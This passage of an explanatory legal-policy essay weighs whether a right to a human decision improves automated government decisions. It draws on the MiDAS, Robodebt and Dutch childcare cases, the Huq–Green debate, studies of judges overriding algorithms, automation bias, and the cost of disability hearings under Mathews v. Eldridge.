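Michigan ran no such trial. Its MiDAS system, which issued the wrongful fraud findings described earlier, compared what unemployed people and their employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for the first month and then claimed benefits seemed to have earned money while claiming. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the claimant no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud. The claimant then owed the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

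The state later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. The 85% error rate mentioned earlier was for the fully automated findings, roughly 34,000 of which were wrong. An employee had taken some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to explain the whole gap unless the employees caught some of the mistakes.

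A right to a human decision would probably have helped here. Fraud requires intent, and an official who telephoned a claimant would often have discovered a simple misunderstanding. But the form of the right would have mattered a great deal. A right to ask for review doesn't help people who don't know a decision exists, but a bar on automated fraud findings would have protected them. The 44% is also a terrible error rate for a human process. An employee who approved whatever MiDAS proposed would have satisfied a weak version of the right and still left thousands of people with false findings of fraud.

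### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly income by simple division. The government divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 by working for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income each time she claimed. People had to disprove the resulting debts, sometimes by finding payslips from years before.

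Officials used to check about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves, often by asking employers for records, whereas Robodebt reached about 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the number of people pursued for unlawful debts at about 433,000 and the total value of those debts at about A$1.76 billion. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

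An official who looked at the student's payslips would have seen that she owed nothing, but one who had to use the averaging method would have reached the same wrong answer as the computer. The mistake was in the policy, which people had chosen. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the method probably did not comply with the law.

Human review existed too, but a correct decision in one case may do little for anyone else. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal and went on pursuing everyone else. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court.

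A right to a human decision might have helped in a cruder way, by making the scheme too expensive. Officials could not have pursued 433,000 people in four years if they had to examine the evidence in every case. But that benefit comes from limiting the state's power, and Australia could have achieved it by enforcing the existing rule that the government must prove a debt.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

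People made most of the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which critics often cite as a failure of automation. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of abusing the benefit and demanded large repayments. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who was not told why the model had selected them.

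Officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit if a parent had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove that she had paid her own share of the fees. A parent who was short by a few hundred euros could owe more than ten thousand. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, on the assumption that about 80% of them were cheating. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and has since recognized roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

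A right to a human decision would probably have helped these parents very little, because they already had human officials and many also had human judges. The model made matters worse by directing suspicion toward foreigners, which discrimination law forbids, but a harsh rule and officials who expected fraud caused most of the harm. An Article 22 claim would also have been difficult, because the score only determined which files the officials were supposed to examine.

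### Better machines or existing machines

Huq regards failures of this kind as reasons to build better systems. In a footnote, he blames "faulty human implementation, not the algorithm itself" if an agency sets up an algorithm so badly that it produces more false positives. He thinks machines can classify and predict with fewer errors than people, so the law should encourage good machines instead of replacing them with humans. He relies on the New York study and on research by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes (2016), who estimated that machine forecasts could cut reoffending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10%.

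He also notes that the US Supreme Court has never recognized a personal right to a correct decision, even for prisoners facing execution. The Court requires procedures that keep the error rate acceptably low across many cases. If the law protects accuracy across the whole system rather than in each case, the human or machine with the lower error rate should decide, and a person who would have won before a less accurate official has no complaint about accuracy.

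Critics answer that the algorithms in actual use are not ideal. Ari Waldman, a law professor, argues in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019) that automated systems are just as prone to mistakes, bias and arbitrariness as people. He cites Colorado's benefits computer, which issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions on health coverage, food stamps and welfare after its launch in 2004. He also describes a program that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the picture.

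These examples support less than Waldman claims. We can conclude little from the number of wrong decisions in Colorado without knowing how many decisions the computer made and how often caseworkers had been wrong before. Researchers deliberately trained the wolf program on misleading pictures to see whether people would notice. But his main point holds, because agencies used the Colorado, Michigan and Australian systems on real people, and Huq's distinction between an algorithm and its implementation would not have helped those people. A defender of human decisions could similarly blame the Miami asylum judges' decisions on faulty training.

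Grove, Kleinberg and their colleagues studied formulas that researchers had checked against known outcomes, whereas MiDAS and Robodebt had passed no such check. Even a small one would have exposed the problems in both. If Michigan staff had investigated 100 of MiDAS's findings before sending any letters, about 85 would have been wrong, assuming the same error rate. The research therefore supports replacing people with systems that have passed a fair test against them, but not the much broader claim that automated decisions contain fewer errors.

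When no one has tested whether an automated system makes fewer errors than people do, a right to a human decision has a practical advantage, because a court can enforce it today, while a better system may never arrive. A legislature could keep that advantage without making the right permanent by requiring human decisions only until an agency shows that its system does better (see "What could the law guarantee instead?").

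### Accurate about what?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi show that the simplest measure of accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can be misleading. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a program that predicts that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Choosing a better measure requires deciding how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one false negative, which can't be determined from data.

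Recorded outcomes may also differ from the ones that matter. Studies of risk tools often count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but many crimes never reach the police, and the police find more crime where they look for it. Someone who commits a minor offense in a heavily policed district is more likely to be recorded as reoffending than someone who does the same elsewhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts record regardless of police activity. This makes the New York result more credible but narrower, because the public worries more about violence than about missed court dates.

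The usual measures of whether errors fall equally on different groups also conflict with one another (see "What could the law guarantee instead?"). Huq thinks returning to human decisions would not solve this, because people can distribute their errors just as unequally and make more of them. A person can also object when an agency uses a predictive tool to answer a question about causes or values, but Huq would call this a complaint about using the wrong method, not about accuracy.

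One of his own examples shows that people may not learn what they want to know even from a good prediction. Flint, Michigan, had used a machine-learning tool to find the water pipes it needed to replace. In 2018 it dropped the tool under pressure from residents, and its crews then found dangerous pipes at a far lower rate. By that measure the city made a bad mistake. But a family whose house the tool had skipped wanted to know that their own water was safe, and they could not learn that from a high success rate on other streets.

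Sometimes designers train a program to predict the wrong outcome without noticing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the program ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. It predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have revealed the problem. Doctors could review many of the patients it had ranked too low and put them forward for extra care, but by Obermeyer's estimate they corrected only a small part of the bias. Training the program to predict illness instead would have corrected far more, raising the Black share of the patients it selected automatically from about 18% to 47%.

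## Does human review remove errors or add them?

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for federal help with housing and was wrongly flagged by an automated background check that gathered information about her from the web. No one discovered the mistake until one official took the trouble to look into it. Huq takes the story from data scientist Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and treats it as perhaps the most powerful illustration of why people want a right to a human decision.

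One argument for human review is that people often know something about their own case that the machine does not. If they can tell someone who has the power to change the decision, that person can correct a mistake the machine could not have found. The argument doesn't depend on humans being more accurate than machines in general. Even Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started the research comparing experts with formulas, accepted a version of it. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

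### Who appeals

Huq answers that if people like Taylor could appeal, some people whom the machine rightly refused would appeal too. He calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. Both groups would tell the reviewer that the machine was wrong, and the reviewer couldn't tell them apart without spending time and money. Huq thinks that even a narrow right, limited to people who were refused and whose scores were close to the cutoff, could add errors.

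Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 6,000 are valid. Its program wrongly denies 300 of the valid claims and wrongly grants 200 of the invalid ones, which leaves 3,800 rightful denials. Half of the wrongly denied people appeal, and so do 30% of the rightly denied, so reviewers hear 150 appeals against wrongful denials and 1,140 against rightful ones. They reverse 80% of the wrongful denials they review and 15% of the rightful ones, which corrects 120 errors and adds 171.

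| | Before appeals | Change | After appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 300 | −120 | 180 |
| Wrongful grants | 200 | +171 | 371 |
| Total errors | 500 | +51 | 551 |
| Total if a wrongful denial counts double | 800 | −69 | 731 |

These reviewers are fairly good and decide about 84% of the appeals correctly. But the program had been right about 88% of the same cases, because most of the people who appealed had invalid claims. The reviewers fix 120 of the program's errors and add 171 new ones.

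The appeals do more good than harm if a wrongful denial is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful grant (171 divided by 120). Huq warns against treating wrongful grants as harmless, because a benefit that goes to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need. If an agency has a fixed number of homes to give out, each wrongful grant leaves another eligible family without one, so the two errors are about equally bad. If the agency pays a benefit to everyone who qualifies, a wrongful grant costs only money, and most people would probably consider a wrongful denial well over 1.4 times as bad.

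The result also depends on the other numbers. If the reviewers reversed 10% of the rightful denials instead of 15%, they would add 114 errors, and the total would fall to 494. The program's accuracy matters even more. About 850 of every 1,000 fully automated fraud findings that Michigan's MiDAS system issued were wrong. With the same rates of appeal and reversal, reviewers would remove 340 of those errors and add about 7. Huq's argument against adding appeals is therefore strong only when the program is accurate.

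### Correcting the record

One of Huq's two further replies to the argument from new facts is that the law often fixes in advance which facts count. If a benefit depends only on income and savings, nothing else a claimant wants to tell a reviewer is relevant. Even a vague standard, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, tends to become a set of narrower rules after officials have applied it thousands of times.

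But specifying which facts count does not ensure that the program has them right. A program can apply a savings limit perfectly and still refuse a woman because its data lists her sister's money as hers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as reasons to let people override a rule or algorithm. Huq's reply deals with some of the unusual facts but not with errors such as the one that affected Taylor.

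Huq also replies that an agency whose program lacks a relevant fact should add that fact for everyone. Correcting cases one at a time leaves the faulty program running and may delay its repair. That is a good reason to fix the program, but Taylor needed somewhere to live in the meantime. Appeals can also reveal what needs fixing, and he accepts that they might be used for this alongside audits.

Huq also relies on his view that the law protects accuracy across a whole system, and compares Taylor's refusal to the wrongful convictions that courts tolerate when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison doesn't quite fit her case, because the standard of proof sets how many unknown errors a court will risk. It doesn't justify leaving an error in place once someone has pointed it out and offered evidence.

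Huq could better reply that Taylor needed a correct record more than a human decision. An official could have checked whether the damaging information was really about her, removed it and run the program again. Credit reporting already works roughly like this. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study in which 1,001 consumers reviewed their credit reports with help from the researchers. Of these, 262 found an error that might matter, 206 got at least one credit agency to change a report, and 129 saw their score change as a result, without anyone having to decide afresh whether they deserved credit.

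A right to correct the record would also deal with many of the Elizabeth Taylors, who can plead with a reviewer but would have to forge a document to change a record. It would not help someone whose new fact the program can't take into account, such as the professor's broken leg. A human has to weigh such facts, and most research on human review concerns how well people do that.

### Officials who override a risk score

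Huq relies on several studies in which officials could depart from a risk score, and a larger study has since had similar results. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people supervised by federal probation officers in the US. The officers scored each person on 15 factors, and the total put the person at one of four risk levels. An officer could then choose a different level with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so in 10.6% of cases, nearly always to raise the level.

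The researchers then looked at who was arrested again within two years. Among people whose level an officer had changed, the original levels scored 67% and the new ones 56% on the pairwise measure used earlier for pretrial tools, where guessing scores 50%.

Much of that fall comes from a policy that let officers move sex offenders to a higher level regardless of the offenders' scores. Where officers used their own judgment, the fall was smaller, from 67% to 63%. The most common reason they gave was a drug or alcohol problem, which was already part of the score.

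The study may count some correct overrides as mistakes, because officers watch high-risk people more closely and this may have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues dismiss this problem too quickly by answering that the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the new levels. The two rates had to match because both count the same people's arrests.

They also summarize earlier research, including a Canadian study by Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent (2018) that Huq cites. Officers in that study changed the risk levels of 237 of 3,646 people, more often downward than upward, and predictions for those 237 became less accurate as well. In a study of 11,008 young offenders in Ohio, the decline in accuracy was too small to rule out chance.

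These results have little bearing on Catherine Taylor's case. The officers were mostly making the score's prediction over again, not hearing appeals, and they usually concluded that the person was more dangerous than the score suggested. Someone who appeals gives the reviewer a particular fact to check, and if only people who were refused can use the right, the reviewer can only help them.

### Sixty-two bail judges

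*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge may override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, and leniency does not make her worse at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, much as the New York study did for a whole court. They again relied on random assignment, using the records of judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

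On average, the overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin.

The good and bad judges used the facts in the score in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the good judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the bad judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The bad judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

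Letting only the good judges override the algorithm would require identifying them. Angelova and colleagues say that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise for that, even with hundreds of cases per judge. They found only that good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This study doesn't test the argument from new facts either, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. The study shows that most of these judges used the extra information in a file badly, but not what they would have done with evidence from the defendant.

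### Sentencing after *Booker*

Huq's best-known example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which set a range for each sentence based on the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Judges had to follow them until *United States v. Booker* (2005), when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Huq regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and judges' new freedom to depart from them as a form of human review.

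He cites research by the economist and legal scholar Crystal Yang, who found that differences between judges' sentences doubled. A defendant could receive six more months in prison just because of which judge got the case. Yang also found that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences grew, after controlling for the offense and the offender's record.

The evidence on race is disputed. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) looked for a sudden change around the time of the decision, to separate its effect from slower trends, and found no evidence that the decision had increased racial disparity. They traced much of the existing gap to prosecutors' choice of charges, which the guidelines did little to control.

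The evidence that judges became less consistent is stronger, but a less consistent court can still be more accurate if the rule it used to follow was bad. At the time of *Booker*, the guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and most people sentenced for crack were Black. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could depart from the guidelines if they disagreed with that ratio. Some of the new variation therefore came from judges refusing to apply a rule that many people considered unjust. Huq grants that the old system had faults and that nobody can judge a disparity without a view of what punishment is for.

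### Why adding a person can make a good program worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

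The outcome depended on which of them was better to begin with. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54 standard deviations. Where the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Two tasks from the same research team, with the same design and equally accurate AI, show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
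| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones also could not tell when the AI was wrong. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average.

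This is the best general evidence for Huq's claim, and it has probably become more relevant with time. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. But in most of these experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task. In the only three that divided the task between them, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Having an official check whether a criminal record belongs to the applicant, while a program does the rest, is closer to dividing the task.

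Reviewers fail partly because they defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, and some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

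Officials may also defer because it protects them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 40%. Albright suggests that judges expect less blame for a mistake when they can say that the algorithm recommended it. The judges followed the advice unevenly, and lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

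Elections also make judges more cautious. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain a defendant, and that they went back to normal soon afterward. The share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested hardly changed.

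Yet people also ignore good advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory study in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In the Wisconsin bail trial described earlier, the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Training officials to trust the machine less would therefore not solve the problem, because they would need to identify the cases in which to trust it less, and few seem able to do so.

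### Green on false assurance

Ben Green of the University of Michigan draws on much of the same evidence but reaches a different conclusion. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, manuals and other documents that call for a human to oversee a government algorithm. Twenty of them, including Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others tell officials to use their discretion or to play a meaningful part in the decision.

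Green finds that people can't reliably carry out the review these policies require. He argues that the policies do harm by making it acceptable to use software that should never have been approved. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the last word. If the software fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses an entry in a government's public register of the algorithms it uses. The entry states that Avola, a program that advises caseworkers, decides nothing itself because a caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", since caseworkers may regard the program's output as objective and feel obliged to accept it.

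Huq concludes that, because human review is weak, governments should build better machines and test them as a whole. Green doesn't want governments to rely on machines to decide alone, because he thinks many of the machines they use are inaccurate or biased. He would require an agency to show that both its program and its human oversight work before using them (see "What could the law guarantee instead?"). Citing Huq, he accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he holds that decisions involving ethics or close attention to context need human judgment.

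Huq and Green disagree mainly because they are considering different kinds of programs. Huq has in mind a program that makes fewer errors than officials do, and a reviewer is likely to make its decisions worse. Green is writing about the programs that agencies have actually bought, which make many errors, most of which a reviewer will miss. Even so, once an agency is using a bad program, a reviewer who catches a third of its mistakes is better than none, provided that the agency doesn't treat the reviewer as a reason to keep the program.

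Green's evidence is also mostly about officials who approve a program's output as it arrives. Automation bias is a serious problem for them because they don't know which of a hundred files contains the mistake. In an appeal, the applicant tells the reviewer where to look and has a strong reason to be thorough. That should weaken automation bias, although an appeal helps only people who know about the decision and can challenge it (see "What else does a guaranteed human decision cost, and who pays?").

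### Reviewers who are there for other reasons

So far the test has been whether a reviewer reduces errors, but correcting output is only one of nine roles that *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists for a person in an automated system. A person could also take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility, slow the process down, help people use the system or represent human values. In the remaining role, the law may require a person simply to preserve a human job.

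Defending review for purposes other than finding errors only returns the argument to the interests that Huq examined one by one. Someone who defends review as a way of slowing the state down has to show that limiting the number of penalties would not work better. The variety of purposes also makes it harder to defend vague laws such as Article 22 of the GDPR, which requires "human intervention" without stating its purpose. A reviewer meant to slow decisions down needs a different workload from one meant to find errors, and a reviewer meant to take the blame needs enough authority to deserve it.

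Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for noticing something machines do badly, adding a person who is supposed to do it well, and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They take no side on whether people or machines should decide, but they want lawmakers to treat automated decisions the way regulators treat railroads and nuclear plants. Those also rely on people working with machines, and their regulators pay attention to how the controls are designed and how the staff work.

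### Where reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers do better when they have information that the program lacks. For example, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them their own grounds for doubting a score.

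People can also soften a rule that they consider too harsh. Virginia gave its judges a risk tool that would have lengthened sentences for young people because they are more likely to reoffend. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), the judges systematically departed from the tool, which limited the harm but also lost some of the tool's benefits. The tool's prediction was correct on average, but the judges may have thought that young people deserve less punishment, which is a moral judgment the tool could not make (see "Does the case extend to decisions that need moral or legal judgment?").

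Face recognition offers a more direct test, because researchers know the right answer. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 12 pairs of photographs each to 801 untrained volunteers. Nine pairs showed different people whom commercial programs had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person.

The volunteers caught some of the mistakes, so a reviewer could reduce the number of false matches. They caught fewer of the mistakes made at stricter security settings. A program at a lax setting may match two people who look only roughly alike, but at the strictest setting in the study it wrongly matches fewer than one pair in 100,000, and people also find those pairs hard to tell apart. The volunteers did better with some programs than with others, even though the programs were about equally accurate.

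Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the volunteers what the program had decided, so automation bias could not affect them as it might a border guard who has just seen the word "match". Three quarters of the pairs were mistakes, whereas a real reviewer would see mostly correct matches and might stop looking carefully. Their result still points to a difficulty for any right to human review. As a program improves, its remaining mistakes are harder for a reviewer to see. An agency can't assume that reviewers who were useful when it bought the program will still be useful after several upgrades.

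## What else does a guaranteed human decision cost, and who pays?

Human decisions take staff time even when the staff decide well, and an agency that spends an hour on one person has an hour less for everyone else. In *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly argued that every added safeguard uses limited resources, so at some point the benefit to the people it protects no longer justifies the resources it takes. Huq applies this argument to human decisions, borrowing the legal scholar Adam Samaha's phrase "undue process" for a procedural step that leaves the people subject to it worse off overall.

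A guaranteed human decision may disadvantage other claimants. In a benefits case that Friendly decided as a judge, two groups of citizens had competing claims, and he wrote that "the Government's interest is to pay the right one".

### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Friendly's argument soon entered constitutional law. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could have had a hearing afterward, with back pay if he won, but he argued that due process entitled him to one before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim after weighing three factors:

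1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would need.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare. But it thought Eldridge probably needed his payments less than people on welfare do, because disability insurance does not depend on being poor. It also expected a hearing to add little, since doctors can set out medical evidence in writing. It held that procedures should suit most cases, not "the rare exceptions", and cited Friendly, who had warned that the cost of extra hearings may "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

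Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called the Court's view of the hardship speculative. Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure, his furniture had been repossessed, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. People in his position waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing.

The test resembles a cost-benefit rule, although the Court did not state it as a formula. A safeguard is worthwhile when V × d is greater than C, where V is the value of what the person could lose, d is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the chance of losing it wrongly, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case.

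### What a hearing costs today

Americans who claim disability benefits still go through much the same steps. A state examiner decides the claim on paper, another examiner reconsiders it if the claimant asks, and a judge holds a hearing if the claimant asks again. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, these steps took an average of 226, 241 and 285 days, according to the Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Administrative Expenses*, part of its budget request. Someone who needed all three would have waited about two years.

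By a rough estimate from the same budget, a hearing costs about $2,400, not counting computers and shared overheads. A year of staff time in the division that holds hearings cost about $196,000, and staff completed 83 hearings for each year of work. By the same method, an examiner's decision on paper costs about $730.

Suppose a right to a human decision led another 100,000 people a year to ask for a hearing. The agency would need about $240 million and 1,200 more staff. If Congress provided neither, the queue would be 100,000 people longer after a year. The agency completes about 395,000 hearings a year, so anyone joining the queue then would wait three months longer. That includes people with valid claims who would have asked for a hearing anyway.

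Even so, these hearings seem to pass the *Mathews* test easily. Disability insurance pays the average recipient about $19,000 a year. If each hearing costs $2,400, hearings are worthwhile as long as at least one in eight restores a year of benefits to someone wrongly refused. Judges granted benefits in 57.6% of their decisions in the year to July 2026, according to agency data published by Chronicle Legal. Not every grant corrects a mistake. Claimants can add new evidence, their health may have worsened, and some grants will themselves be wrong. But the hearings could pass even if most grants corrected no mistake.

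This supports a right to a second look more than a right to a human look, because human examiners made the refusals that judges overturn. If accurate software replaced the examiners, fewer of the people asking for hearings would have valid claims, and the share of useful hearings might fall below one in eight. With software as bad as Michigan's MiDAS, nearly every hearing would be worth its cost. The result of the test therefore depends on the benefit and the system, which counts against a general right but in favor of hearings in many particular settings.

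### Which delays software could shorten

Human decisions can be made faster than they have been. Disability hearings took an average of 357 days in fiscal year 2024 but 266 days in early fiscal year 2026, according to the Social Security Administration, and judges still decided every case. In March, the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) reported that the wait was the shortest in two decades.

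The improvement may not last. The agency expected unfinished hearings to rise from 281,000 to 349,000 over fiscal year 2026, because people were requesting hearings faster than judges could complete them. *New OHO Report Posted* (2026), a post on a Social Security blog, points to heavy overtime in the hearings office at the expense of the rest of the agency. If that is right, people waiting for other services have borne some of the burden, as Friendly would have predicted.

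The Social Security Administration plans to use software to help staff read medical files and write decisions, which could shorten the time they spend on both. In its budget, the agency assumes that staff will complete 121 hearings for each year of work in fiscal year 2027, up from 83 in 2025. A judge could still decide all of those cases, but fully automating the decisions would remove the wait for a judge.

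Other delays would remain. Hospitals take time to send records, and patients have to wait for examinations. In fiscal year 1973, the agency ordered new examinations in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. Claimants have 60 days to ask for each further step, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans, and they may need that time to find a lawyer. The law also requires that a disability has lasted, or can be expected to last, at least a year, which may be impossible to judge early in an illness.

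Automating only the first decision could just move the delay to the appeal. If software wrongly refused a claim within a day, the claimant would still wait about nine months for a judge, unless the agency used some of the time it saved to hold more hearings.

### Who keeps the savings

Money saved on procedure can go to other claimants, as Friendly's argument suggests it will, but an agency or legislature can also keep it. The Social Security budget for 2027 plans some of both. It cuts spending on the division that holds hearings by about 5%, but sets targets of 26% more completed hearings than in 2026 and a fall in the average wait from 270 days to 240. If staff miss those targets, the cut will remain but waits may not get shorter.

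The agency's total staff has also shrunk, from 57,998 in fiscal year 2024 to an estimated 51,205 in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026). Judges still decided hearings throughout this period, so a government can take resources from claimants whether or not it automates decisions.

Taxpayers may bear the cost of a right to a human decision, and they might reasonably accept it, so the money need not come from people in need. Supporters of automation could answer this objection by having the legislature reserve the savings from automation for shorter queues or higher benefits, but until it does, they cannot count those gains in their favor.

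### Lead pipes and criminal records

A public body can also lose by giving up a system that works, as Flint did with its model for finding dangerous water pipes. Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic in 2019 that crews using the model in 2017 found pipes to replace at about 70% of the homes where they dug. Many residents wanted every house checked, and the city dropped the model in 2018. The rate then fell to about 15%, with crews digging at 10,531 homes to find 1,567 with lead pipes. At the earlier rate, finding that many would have taken about 2,240 digs.

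That comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because crews had already replaced many of the pipes that were easiest to predict, so the model's success rate would probably have fallen too. The city brought the model back in 2019 under a legal settlement. Flint's residents did not have a right to a human decision; they put political pressure on the city. The case shows how much a city can lose when it stops using a good predictive model, and a law that barred automated decisions could cause a similar loss. A right to review would cause one only if a great many people used it.

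Criminal records show more clearly what automation can add. Many American states let people clear old convictions but require them to apply. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr (2020) found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan had cleared a conviction within five years of qualifying. Many did not know they could, and others faced fees, paperwork or a court hearing. In April 2023, Michigan began clearing many old convictions automatically, and officials expected more than a million people to benefit at the start. The state had also widened eligibility, so automation explains only part of the increase, but it reached people who would never have applied.

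Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, uses record clearance as an example of where the law should require automation. She cites the legal scholar Colleen Chien, who argues for moving the administrative burden from the person with the record to the state. A right to human review would not interfere with automatic clearance, since few people would contest having their record cleared. Only a ban on automated decisions that included favorable ones would prevent it, and lawmakers could exempt those.

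The Michigan figures are a more serious problem for rights that people have to invoke. If only 6.5% of people apply to clear a criminal record, even though it can keep them out of jobs and housing, many people will probably never ask for a human decision either.

### Who uses the right

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court expected most people to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until then, because they would have little to lose. People use a right less when they have to find out about it, fill in forms and go without money while they wait.

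These obstacles do not affect everyone equally. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals to a human. The Supreme Court observed in *Goldberg* that a person who loses welfare has to concentrate on finding the means to live, which makes it harder to challenge the officials who stopped the payments (passage reproduced in the Constitutional Law Reporter's *Goldberg v. Kelly*, 2015). A right to human review may therefore help most the people who were already best able to look after themselves.

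Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* (2024) describes how some people avoid AI systems and receive personal treatment from humans instead, even without a legal right to it. The title refers to this unearned ability. Rich litigants hire lawyers while others rely on legal software, and social media companies give prominent users human attention while automated systems moderate everyone else. Software that looks for child mistreatment can flag poor families who use public insurance for mental health care, while a richer family that pays a private therapist for the same condition stays out of the data.

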